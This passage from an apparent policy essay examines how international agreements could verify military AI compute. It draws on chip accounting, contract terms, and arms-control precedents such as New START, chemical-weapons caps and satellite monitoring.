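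The invented developer in the worked balance has 1,000,000 H100e. If it assigns 60,000 of them to classified government work and an auditor accepts this on trust, the auditor can't rule out a hidden programme using that 6% of the fleet, however good the logs are for everything else. Removing those chips from both supply and declared use wouldn't change the residual, and the 60,000 H100e would still be unexamined.

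It would be better to treat the chips like leased ones and move them to the ministry's balance from a date the ministry confirms in writing. The auditor could then check that the machines were physically separate and that the developer's researchers couldn't send jobs to them. If a cloud company owns the chips, they would be subtracted from its balance.

Lending a model is different, because a ministry can run it on its own chips without changing the developer's chip supply. The ministry could also train the model further. The hidden stage of agent training estimated earlier needed between 3 million and 83 million H100-hours, which a machine the size of El Capitan could supply in 3 to 79 days.

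Contracts can limit this risk. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it deploys its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps cleared employees involved. If those terms hold, the Pentagon doesn't receive a copy of the model to retrain, and some OpenAI staff can see how the Pentagon uses it. With the government's permission, those staff could tell an auditor how many chip-hours the Pentagon used and whether any model had changed, without revealing anyone's prompts.

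A Senate bill would have the Pentagon set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reports would go to the Pentagon as the customer, so a foreign verifier would learn nothing from them unless the government shared them.

Commercial data centres on military land are another mixed case. The US Army wants to lease land at nine bases for such centres. According to its notice, quoted in Wilkins (2026), *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, it will refuse proposals that don't include power generation. An auditor of the private tenant might need the Army's permission to enter, and if the site generates its own power, there might be no utility bill to check.

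### Options for an agreement

States could exempt a declared, capped quantity of military compute. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets each member keep up to one tonne of the most tightly controlled chemicals for research, medicine and protection. Standard nuclear safeguards agreements also let a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for uses such as submarine reactors, provided it tells the IAEA the total quantity.

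A compute cap that armies would accept might be very large compared with a hidden AI programme, whereas a tonne is small compared with a chemical arsenal. The Pentagon's request alone could pay for at least 15 of the largest programmes in the 2–5% range. An equal cap would also affect rivals very differently. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. A cap of 1 million H100e for each military would exceed the combined computing power of every Ascend 910C that Huawei had sold by March 2026, but it could force the United States to cut its plans. The United States would probably refuse equal caps, and China would probably refuse unequal ones.

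Counting the chips at each site would reveal less than checking what they run. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged the numbers and locations of their missiles and bombers, and inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. For compute, inspectors could count racks behind screens and compare the count with satellite estimates. This would help enforce a limit on how much compute a military owns, but not a ban on agent training. States may also refuse to list their most valuable data centres for an enemy that could bomb them. Such arrangements can also end, as New START did when it expired in February 2026, after Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

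Managed access goes further by letting inspectors into a site while the host shields its secrets. The IAEA and the Chemical Weapons Convention both use it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work beside staff at laboratories and data centres and question them, as inspectors do at nuclear plants and banks. That seems realistic for a commercial site. At a military site, the code and data that would distinguish an agent from a permitted tool may be secret, so shielding them could defeat the purpose of the visit.

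Inspectors could verify limits on chip production without entering military sites. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. If a verifier knew how many chips a country had made and imported, it could subtract the chips in civilian fleets to find the most that the military could have. The counts would have to be very precise, though. With 5 million H100e in civilian hands, a 1% error in the civilian count is 50,000 H100e, which is enough for a hidden programme.

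High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with accelerators, is scarce in China, which would make it a good part to count there. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. That would still be far more than one secret programme needs. The shortage is also easing, and Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Governments may resist production limits most strongly, since a limit meant for armies would also restrict hospitals and businesses.

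If states refuse all of these, each can still rely on its own intelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union verified their 1972 arms agreements with satellites and other "national technical means", and each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal what it was meant to detect. A similar promise not to hide cooling equipment would make estimates like the one for Horinger more dependable.

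Satellites are better at counting missile silos than at judging what a chip is doing. Baker and colleagues list intelligence as one of six layers of verification because a state may be able to use it without the other side's consent, but they call its effectiveness unclear and note that third parties would struggle to verify it. A government that learned of a secret cluster from a spy might be unable to prove it without exposing the spy. Outsiders also can't tell how good the existing intelligence is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives an estimate based on public information and can only express the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible one.
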